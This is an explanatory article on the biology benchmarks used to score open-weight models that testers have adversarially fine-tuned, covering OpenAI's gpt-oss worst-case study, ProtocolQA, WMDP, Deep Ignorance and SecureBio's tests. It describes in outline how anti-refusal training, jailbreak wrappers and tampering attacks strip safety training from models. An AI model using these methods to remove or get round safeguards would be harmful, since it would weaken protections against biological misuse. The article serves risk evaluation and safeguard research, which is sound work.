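# Biology benchmarks used to score adversarially fine-tuned open models

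## Why developers fine-tune an open model before testing it for biological risk

AI companies worry that some of a large language model's answers about biology could help a person make a biological weapon, so they run benchmarks before releasing a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets testers compare models with one another and with people. When anyone will be able to download the model, some developers first retrain it as an attacker might, then run the benchmarks on the retrained version. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and published the method in some detail.

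### Open weights and refusals

Training a language model produces a set of numbers called parameters or weights. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can run and retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) prefers this term to "open source" because the training data and code usually stay private. The framework, a joint document of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, stresses that release cannot be undone. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. It also cannot monitor what they do with those copies or cut off a user who abuses them, as it could with a model on its own servers.

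Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with weapons. A model's refusal rate is the share of these requests that it declines. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports refusal rates for 52 open and closed models, ranging from under 10% to almost 100%. The rate is useful for a closed model because people use the model as the company serves it. Developers of open models have relied on the same kind of figure. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on the gpt-oss experiment, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples, and object that such a figure describes only the version that the developer released.

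The objection is strong because a model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, which the user now holds. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller body of material, can change that tendency. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that this can often be done cheaply, though the effort required varies and is not always clear. It can even happen unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. Anyone who retrains a model can also post the result online for others to use, and "uncensored" versions of several open models were already in circulation when OpenAI ran its experiment.

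The two measurements diverged widely for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test that wraps forbidden requests in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The released model avoided an unsafe answer in roughly 98% to 99% of cases, depending on the category. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, a result that could be mistaken for ignorance of the subject. After adversarial fine-tuning, the same model scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

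### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker with the weights could fine-tune a model. Anti-refusal training makes the model answer requests that its developer trained it to decline. It gives access to what the model can already do and is not meant to teach it any biology. Domain-specific training is meant to make the model better at biology by training it further on specialist material and on using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI calls both malicious fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning is the more neutral name for this work when a tester does it, imitating a capable attacker to measure the result. OpenAI did not release the weights it produced this way.

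A laboratory with no ill intent could raise an open model's dangerous abilities along with its useful ones by fine-tuning the model for its own science. This is because most of the skills in question are dual-use, meaning they serve both ordinary research and harm.

Testers combine anti-refusal training with domain-specific training to approach the capability ceiling, the most a model can do after the best realistic effort to draw out its abilities. That effort is usually called elicitation, and it can involve training, tools or careful prompting. OpenAI also uses anti-refusal training to make "helpful-only" versions of closed models, including ChatGPT agent, for its tests, because users sometimes get past refusals there too. Domain-specific training matters far more once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer control who trains the model or on what.

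Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology in the gpt-oss experiment came from anti-refusal training and the browser. Even after extra training on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model remained below the experts at that task. So for this model, at least, an attacker would have gained more by unlocking existing ability than by teaching new biology. That may not hold for a model with less thorough earlier training. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, and the researchers expected targeted gains and no dramatic shift.

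### The gpt-oss experiment

Developers running this kind of test have to assume a particular attacker, because what can be done with a model depends on who is using it. Wallace and colleagues assume a technically skilled adversary who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialist data. This adversary can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing time, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model of the same level from scratch. An attacker who could build one would have little need for OpenAI's model, so its release would make little difference to them.

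The assumed attacker has much more expertise than the person described in OpenAI's risk threshold. The company's Preparedness Framework sets the High level at the point where a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A novice could not do this retraining, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They treat their result as helping to estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. An expert could still help a novice by retraining the model and releasing a copy for the novice to download.

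OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grading procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and used the same training system as for its own reasoning models. One part of the training rewarded the model for complying with requests it had originally been trained to refuse. This cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, while scores on a general test of graduate-level science held up. For biology, the researchers also trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, and added specialist data, some of it from public benchmarks. They used the model's highest reasoning setting throughout.

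OpenAI used the result to judge whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The first question concerns absolute risk and the second marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. OpenAI answered no to both.

The assessment of marginal risk depended a good deal on timing. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureBio, which also tested gpt-oss from outside, found that the adversarially fine-tuned version generally did better than DeepSeek's model without such fine-tuning. While the work was under way, two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its own fine-tuned model. If the comparison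 had ended a few weeks earlier, the release might have looked like more of an advance. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open models to the High level without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method before publication. The evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on protocol errors, wrote a new test from laboratory protocols that are not online, and replaced an outdated virology test with its current version. It rejected a proposal to drop one public test, ProtocolQA, from its thresholds. The reviewers said the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed but thought that removing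 it would leave a major gap.

The "worst case" result is a lower bound on the model's capability, because it shows only what one well-equipped company managed to get out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, and that more elaborate set-ups might have got more out of it. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the original training text and cut back several biology datasets, and they leave open whether an attacker could restore the removed knowledge. They have some evidence that this would not be easy. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology-related text as gpt-oss, but it did no better on biology tests once both had gone through the same anti-refusal training.

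### From the fine-tuned model to a verdict

Getting from a fine-tuned model to a statement about risk takes several steps, starting with the choice of questions. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon by letting them make one, so evaluators mostly use proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that they think need the same skills as dangerous ones. A typical task is finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. In Wallace and colleagues' paper, Gryphon was the only one of the four main biology tests on which the released model refused a substantial number of questions, a sign of how harmless the other tests look.

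A program then scores multiple-choice answers by comparing them with the answer key. Free-text answers need judgement, so OpenAI uses a second language model to grade them. For the Gryphon questions, this grader used a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked its marks against those of a biosecurity expert.

A percentage alone means little, so evaluators compare it with an expert baseline, the score of specialists on the same test. For its new protocol test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had 12 biologists with doctorates answer the questions. It used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, which is a benchmark score that a developer treats as a sign, though not proof, that a model may have reached a level of risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and decided that the model had not reached High. According to Wallace and colleagues, a decision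 about risk also depends on threat models and the available safeguards.

Two problems with a benchmark's questions, contamination and saturation, can make its scores a poor measure of a model's ability. Contamination is overlap between a test and what the model has trained on or can look up, and it raises the score without raising the model's general ability. Saturation occurs when scores are so high, or so close together, that the test no longer distinguishes between models. For example, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and the older GPT-4o all scored above 0.98 out of 1 in most categories of OpenAI's older refusal test, which OpenAI plans to stop publishing. Adversarial fine-tuning can worsen both problems because it trains the model on material close to the subject of the tests and raises its scores.

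### Which developers do it

Fine-tuning before testing has not become routine, but Thinking Machines Lab did it for two open-weight models released in 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), dated 15 July, describes "refusal-suppressed variants" of the model, made to estimate what it could do in biology and other dangerous fields without its safeguards. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), dated 30 July, describes the same procedure for the smaller model. The company's essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published a day later, mentions a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities, alongside internal tests and work by four outside organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The two cards give refusal scores for the released models but no biology scores for the variants, so readers of the cards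 must take that conclusion largely on trust.

As a further precaution with a later model, Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab at first offered it only through the company's own service and planned to release the weights once outside safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 5 November 2026).

Meta did not adversarially fine-tune Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, before testing it for biological and chemical risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) covers both areas with a broad set of public and private tests. According to the report, Meta left out adversarial fine-tuning because it assumes a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. Meta calls fine-tuning a valuable direction and intends to explore it in future evaluations.

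Meta states its assumption about the attacker, but Zhang (2026), in the Tsinghua University master's thesis *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that risk assessments routinely leave the attacker implicit or poorly specified. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test. OpenAI describes an attacker with a million dollars or more to spend on retraining, and Meta describes one who would not know how to begin, so a reassuring result about one does not carry over to the other.

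Meta's reason also seems weaker than it first appears, because a user who cannot retrain a model can download a copy that somebody else has retrained. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, which confines the risk mostly to well-resourced actors. But Code World Model is much smaller, with 32 billion parameters compared with 975 billion for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab did test with its refusals suppressed.

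Meta's Code World Model scored at or below comparable open models in biology. Refusals were rare in those tests, so anti-refusal training would probably have changed the scores very little. But Meta tested its model and the three models it was compared with without domain-specific training, so the comparison doesn't show how much more biology each could learn.

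## Public question sets such as ProtocolQA and WMDP

Meta and OpenAI took some of their biology tests from question sets that anyone can download. These sets are cheap to run, and outsiders can use them to repeat a developer's measurement, but anyone training a model can also see the questions and often the answers. The two public sets that matter most for adversarially fine-tuned open models are ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure, and WMDP, which tests knowledge of facts closely related to dangerous ones.

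### The parts of LAB-Bench

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. Its documentation lists eight parts, all multiple-choice. ProtocolQA covers protocols, the written step-by-step instructions for an experiment. LitQA2 and SuppQA cover scientific papers and their supplements, FigQA and TableQA cover figures and tables, DbQA covers biological databases, and SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios cover DNA and protein sequences. FutureHouse held some questions back from the public version so that developers could not train on all of them.

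LAB-Bench measures usefulness in ordinary research. *BioAlchemy* (2026), for example, turns biology papers into training material for reasoning models and uses LAB-Bench's SeqQA, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios to check whether the training helped. Researchers treat a higher score as a sign of success in that setting, but as a sign of risk in an adversarially fine-tuned model.

ProtocolQA is the most relevant to misuse. A novice following written instructions is likely to get stuck when an experiment fails, and a model that could explain the failure would replace an experienced colleague. Cloning Scenarios is the next most relevant. Its questions require several steps of planning how to assemble pieces of DNA, and the documentation describes them as "human-hard". SeqQA is less informative. Meta describes it as 15 kinds of common sequence task, and biologists already have software for much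 of that work, so a good score shows little about what a model would add.

LitQA2 asks for information typically found in only one specific paper. Meta ran it twice, once with the models answering from memory and once with a search tool whose library held every paper in the question set. The tool raised scores greatly, and LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench part in Meta's report on which any of the four open-weight models reached the level of the human experts. But this setup was generous, because someone searching the open web would not have a library guaranteed to contain the answer.

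*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight tests and reports that the best scores on two parts of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, more than doubled over the period covered. The top models passed the expert baseline on Cloning Scenarios without any tools, but not on ProtocolQA. In *LABBench2*, which introduces LAB-Bench's successor, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) confirm that models have overtaken people on Cloning Scenarios, but they repeat an old warning that the human scores on that part need careful reading.

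### A ProtocolQA question, step by step

Each ProtocolQA question is based on a published protocol with a step changed or removed so that the protocol would fail. The model reads the altered protocol and a description of the failed result, and has to work out which step to change or add.

A yoghurt recipe can stand in for a laboratory protocol. The cook heats milk, lets it cool until lukewarm, stirs in a spoonful of live yoghurt and keeps the mixture warm overnight. Suppose the question writer deletes the cooling step, presents the shortened recipe and says that the milk was still liquid in the morning. The options might be to use a bigger spoonful, stir for longer, let the milk cool first or leave the jar in the refrigerator. The answer is to let the milk cool, because very hot milk kills the bacteria that thicken it.

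Nothing in the shortened recipe looks wrong, so the model has to identify what is missing. It also has to connect the omission to this particular symptom, since many other mistakes would spoil the yoghurt in other ways. An experienced cook does something similar when a friend calls about a failed batch.

A model can also answer a ProtocolQA question without understanding what the missing step was for. The protocols are published, so a model that has memorised the original in training, or can look it up, can compare the two versions and spot the omission. When OpenAI tested models with a browser, it blocked a list of websites, including protocols.io, where scientists share their methods. It also ran a program to flag browsing sessions that looked like cheating, and staff checked each flagged session by hand. These measures do not stop a model from using protocols it has already memorised.

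### OpenAI's short-answer version

OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA turns 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The model being tested is given the altered protocol and the failed result but no answer options. It writes a short answer, which GPT-4o grades.

OpenAI calls this free-text version harder and more realistic. Random guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the answers right, but a blind guess in free text is almost always wrong. The options also contain hints. In the yoghurt question, the words "let the milk cool" name the missing step, so a model only has to recognise that it makes sense. Without the options, the model has to think of cooling itself and choose it over a dozen other plausible fixes. A person trying to work out why a real experiment failed has no list of options either.

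Free-text answers are harder to mark reliably. The marker has to decide whether a differently worded repair amounts to the correct one, and how to score an answer that suggests six repairs, including the right one. Laurent and colleagues note that models tend to offer several changes at once, and in their own version they added an instruction to return only a single important error.

Meta kept the multiple-choice format and used 82 questions, so its ProtocolQA scores are not directly comparable to OpenAI's.

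On the short-answer version, the highest score went to o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored lower than o3. Wallace and colleagues put it slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, but it had the help of a browser and extra training that DeepSeek's model did not get. Every model scored below 42%, the median for the scientists with doctorates who took the same test, and well below the higher expert mark of 54%. The two OpenAI documents describe that higher mark differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the experts' 80th percentile, and the model card calls it a consensus baseline.

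OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question, so the low scores reflect wrong answers. Meta's results on the easier multiple-choice version are limited but consistent with this. All four open-weight models it tested, including the released gpt-oss-120b, also scored below the human experts.

Each of the 108 questions is worth just under one percentage point. A score near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, assuming, as is usual, that the questions are a random sample of those FutureHouse might have written. The slight lead over DeepSeek's model is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between the experts' median and the 54% mark is only 13 questions.

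### The correction after METR's review

OpenAI revised its ProtocolQA scores before publishing them. When METR reviewed the fine-tuning experiment, it urged OpenAI to check the test's reliability further. METR reports that an earlier version had overestimated performance and that OpenAI corrected the faults, which METR does not describe, and reran all the models. OpenAI also reran o3 with the list of blocked websites, so that o3 and gpt-oss faced the same restriction.

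METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 was already close to the High threshold and had scored above the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except this one. METR inferred that the ProtocolQA score could be especially important in deciding whether OpenAI would designate a model as High.

That is a lot to rest on 108 short answers marked by a language model. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss had also outscored the experts on ProtocolQA, none of the four tests would have shown it falling short of them, and the case for a rating below High would have needed other evidence. The correction made the model look less capable and its release look safer. This is no reason to distrust the correction, since an outside reviewer had asked for the checks. Still, marking errors can move a model towards or away from a risk threshold, just as real ability can.

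OpenAI's new test of unpublished protocols, TroubleshootingBench, somewhat reduced the reliance on ProtocolQA. METR notes that o3 scored below the expert threshold on that test too.

### BioLP-Bench and newer protocol tests

BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, is the public benchmark most similar to ProtocolQA. It also consists of laboratory protocols with mistakes in them. According to Meta, the model must find the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore other changes that don't affect the outcome. In the yoghurt recipe, a harmless change might be using a wooden spoon instead of a metal one. These changes distract the model from the mistake, whereas a ProtocolQA question helps the model find it by describing the failed result. The benchmark covers 11 common techniques, and a language model marks the open-ended answers.

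BioLP-Bench is hard for open models. In Meta's report, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0%, the best of the four models, and Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5%. The benchmark is not useful for evaluating the fine-tuned gpt-oss because OpenAI included it in the training data.

Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, because models had come near to full marks, or had passed people, on several parts of the original. It has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in the new ProtocolQA2. Specialists again introduce an error into a protocol and describe an unambiguous bad result, but the protocols are longer and more complex. For some questions, the model must find the error in the published document itself, such as a PDF. Some protocols came from the specialists' own unpublished work, so a model cannot answer those questions by comparing the protocol with a published original.

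Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, depending on the model and the family of tasks. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, including open answers and material that the model has to retrieve or read from a file. They made these changes together, so the drop does not show how much of the old scores came from the multiple-choice format alone. With a drop this large, a threshold set on ProtocolQA cannot carry over to ProtocolQA2. A developer who switches would need new expert scores, or an unchanged model would seem much less capable.

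The successor to Cloning Scenarios requires a model to design a complete procedure, which software then simulates to see whether it would work. The published scores are a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains. With only 14 tasks, one more success raises the score by seven points, and stronger models have since replaced those in the comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

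Another recent test, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), has no planted errors. It comes from the laboratory-software company Benchling and contains 149 tasks drawn from real changes that scientists made to published protocols. The model has to work out how to adapt a procedure and what else must change as a result, whereas ProtocolQA tests only the separate skill of repairing a faulty protocol. Answers are scored against a weighted list of points, which scientists with doctorates and at least three years of laboratory experience have reviewed. Like *BenchBench-Protocol*, *K-Bench* (2026), which is built from requests that scientists sent to an AI agent, lacks a clean answer key because its tasks are closer to real work.

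These newer tests did not exist when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss in August 2025. They make it easier to measure useful ability in biology, but they do not settle how much risk of misuse a model poses. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that even LABBench2 leaves out physical lab work and the repeated attempts that real research takes over days or weeks.

### WMDP

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A large group of researchers led by Nathaniel Li released it in March 2024. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Specialists wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to knowledge that would help someone develop a weapon.

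WMDP is widely used in academic studies of tampering, in which researchers build a safeguard into an open-weight model and then try to undo it by further training. This is partly because the questions are public, marking is automatic, and even a base model without chat training can take the test. WMDP also comes with about 24,000 related scientific documents, available on registration, which researchers can use to make a model forget the material or to retrain it when they play the attacker.

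Recent open models do very well on WMDP-Bio. The scores below are Meta's and cover released models without adversarial fine-tuning. They are percentages of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 15.9 ± 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 25.0 ± 3.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 12.5 ± 2.3 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 17.7 ± 2.7 |

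Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b is clearly ahead on BioLP-Bench. Code World Model comes last on WMDP-Bio and second on BioLP-Bench, although its lead over Llama there is within the margin of error. Knowing the facts and finding the fault in a procedure are evidently separate abilities, and a model's WMDP-Bio score is a poor predictor of its BioLP-Bench score. The top models score 86% on WMDP-Bio, which leaves little room for adversarial fine-tuning to show an effect.

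gpt-oss-120b matched the best score in the table even though OpenAI had filtered its training text. The filter may have targeted a narrower range of material than WMDP covers, a strong reasoning model may be able to work out many of the answers, or some of the questions may not require the knowledge they are meant to test.

### Answers without questions

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions. This is probably because question writers tend to word the correct option more carefully, and with more qualifications, than the false ones.

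The researchers then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what guessing would give. All three picked the right option for 405 questions (32% of the set), whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. At least one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

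O'Brien and colleagues classified the 405 questions as exploitable by shortcut and excluded them, leaving 868. The table shows how this changed the scores of their own models, trained with and without filtered data, and of three other small open models. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
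| Unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Model with weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Model with strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers the scores of the unfiltered model and the three outside models by eight to ten points. Meta used all 1,273 questions, so its scores of 78% to 86% probably include some of the same inflation. A fixed amount can't be subtracted to correct for this, because Meta's models are much larger and may benefit less from the shortcuts.

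The discarded shortcut questions still measure some biology knowledge. The strong filter, which removed biology from the training text but left general test-taking skill mostly intact, lowered the score on these questions by 24 points. One explanation is that a model that knows some biology can often recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question. The smaller set is a stricter test than the full one, but it leaves out some questions that measure real knowledge.

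O'Brien and colleagues also tried a format that presents the question with each possible answer separately. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. This works for only 1,076 of the questions, because the others require comparing the options, as with "all of the above". Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice set but 46.3% in this format. Tulu 3 8B, which had scored lower than Llama on the full set, scored higher in this format, at 49.8%.

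### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tested whether a model can be made hard to retrain for harm. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, rather than training it to refuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

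The strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it passed suspicious documents to a small classifier trained to tell worrying ones from ordinary biology, and let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

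Both filtered models still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, even on the 868 harder questions. The strong filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. To test whether the filtered models had merely had less practice with multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 such questions from another benchmark. Both gained about two points and the gap did not change, so the lower score seems to come from missing knowledge.

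O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of scientific documents for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 305 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The longest attack they found in ten earlier studies ran for 3,000 steps, and several stopped at 20 or fewer. Existing safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood the full attack better than models protected in other ways. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, which is useful because most people who retrain an open model have no harmful purpose. The same harmless training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

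This attack was long by academic standards but inexpensive, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The attacker Wallace and colleagues envisaged had the resources to train for much longer. They did not publish how many steps or examples their own training used, so nobody can compare the two attacks directly. The models also differ greatly. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving their unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, whereas gpt-oss-120b scored 86%.

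Another limit is that the filter, the attack and the test are all based on WMDP. The researchers drew their list of forbidden terms from WMDP's document collection, trained the attacked models on that collection, and scored them on WMDP's questions. This is a fair way to find out whether filtering can work at all, but it gives less assurance about dangerous knowledge that WMDP's writers did not think of. A filter built this way could miss that knowledge, and the test could not detect it.

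The multiple-choice format also made some of the results harder to interpret. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues altered a model's internal signals while it read a question, without changing its weights. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but it failed when the models could not see the options together. The researchers suspect that the attack had taught the models a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, they trained models on documents in which they had falsified the biology, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. They think that text resembling biology may have been enough to help the models exploit patterns in the options. A rise in WMDP-Bio scores after adversarial fine-tuning may therefore be partly a gain in test technique, and reports of such a rise should also include results from the version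 without visible options.

Filtering may also be less effective in other kinds of open model. Models such as Evo 2 learn from DNA and protein sequences rather than written language, and their developers leave out data on dangerous pathogens. Scale, an AI data company that studied such models with several universities and safety organisations, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in them anyway and that common techniques can recover it. The researchers used their own test, BioRiskEval, so their finding does not contradict the WMDP result, but it is a reason not to extend the *Deep Ignorance* finding to every model that handles biology.

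A language model that lacks certain knowledge may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write another 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and let the models read that summary before answering. The filtered models then did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the text, but no combination of defences held when attackers both supplied the summary and fine-tuned the model. This is directly relevant to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained to search the web. The researchers think the danger is limited because a person with the same search tool could read the same papers without a model. They also designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so a good score shows that the model can find an answer in the text, not that it could explain a difficult paper to someone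 unable to follow it.

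## The Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's related tests

WMDP and ProtocolQA draw largely on published material, but laboratory workers also rely on advice from colleagues, much of which is never published. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can give such advice. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was scored on the VCT and three other SecureBio tests. Meta and Reflection AI have since used SecureBio's tests on their own open-weight models.

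### What the VCT asks and leaves out

Each VCT question describes a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, including 221 with an image.

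The web-search filter makes the VCT useful for testing a model with a browser, because a model that does well gives help that a non-expert did not get from a search engine. Even virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The VCT excludes general molecular and cell biology, which virologists share with many other scientists, and a small part of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to put in a test. It covers standard methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods, all of which researchers use every day for beneficial work. The VCT is therefore a proxy test. A high score shows that a model is good at troubleshooting in virology, but gives no direct evidence about the excluded material.

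One objection to the VCT is that anyone who can ask such a detailed question must already know a good deal of virology. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced help. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the beginner can describe the problem as well as the virologist who wrote the question, and a beginner might leave out the one detail that identifies the fault.

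### The three related tests

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers much of the general laboratory work that the VCT omits. Its 200 questions are about methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is closer to the threat that worries developers, because it covers practical work with a short list of human pathogens that experts considered especially open to misuse. Its July 2026 release has 100 questions. SecureBio modelled both tests on the VCT but made them text-only, so any language model can take them in full.

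World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, across many fields of biology. It had 70 questions when OpenAI used it in 2025 and now has 96. The model writes free-text answers, and a grader checks each one against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. Biologists with doctorates average below 14%.

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes these three tests as non-public, which makes them harder to train on than WMDP.

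Some of the four tests are more relevant to misuse than others. A good MBCT score is the least worrying, because the methods it tests are so common that a novice could find help with them in many places. A good HPCT score is more worrying. If fine-tuning raised a model's HPCT score and left its MBCT score unchanged, the average of the two would understate the increase in the more important score.

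### Scoring a multiple-response question

The versions of the VCT, MBCT and HPCT that developers have used for open models consist of multiple-response questions. For each question, the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no others.

The yoghurt recipe from the previous section can show how this works. Suppose the milk is still liquid in the morning, and the question asks which of these could explain it:

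- The milk was too hot when the cook added the live yoghurt.
- The kitchen was too cold overnight.
- The live yoghurt was too old.
- The cook used full-fat milk.
- The cook used a glass jar.

The first three are correct. A cook who chooses only the first two gets no marks, the same as a cook who chooses the last two.

Someone guessing at random has to decide whether to include each statement. Five statements allow 32 (2⁵) possible selections, only one of which is correct, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on a question with five options and a single correct answer. Questions in the newest version of the VCT have between four and ten statements, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from about 6% with four statements to 0.1% with ten.

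The format also penalises partial knowledge. Suppose a person judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 90% per statement, it is 59%. On the same assumptions, the experts' average of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and the 43.8% that OpenAI's o3 scored on the full VCT would correspond to about 85%. These figures are rough because the number of statements varies and mistakes tend to occur together. Still, experts who score 22% may know most of the material in a question, and a modest advantage on each statement can double the final score.

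The same percentage means different things in different formats. A score of 40% is twice the guessing rate on a single-choice test with five options, but about thirteen times the guessing rate on a multiple-response test with five statements. Subtracting the guessing rate would not make the scores comparable, because a model can also answer a single-choice question by ruling out the other options. In a multiple-response question, the number of correct statements is not given, so ruling out some statements does not show whether the rest are correct.

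Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, a private test of practical laboratory knowledge, uses both formats, with 200 questions that have one correct answer and 100 that have several. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on the first group and 42.2% on the second, while Code World Model scored 69.5% and 28.7%. All four models that Meta tested scored at least 30 points lower on the second group. The format may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups contain different questions.

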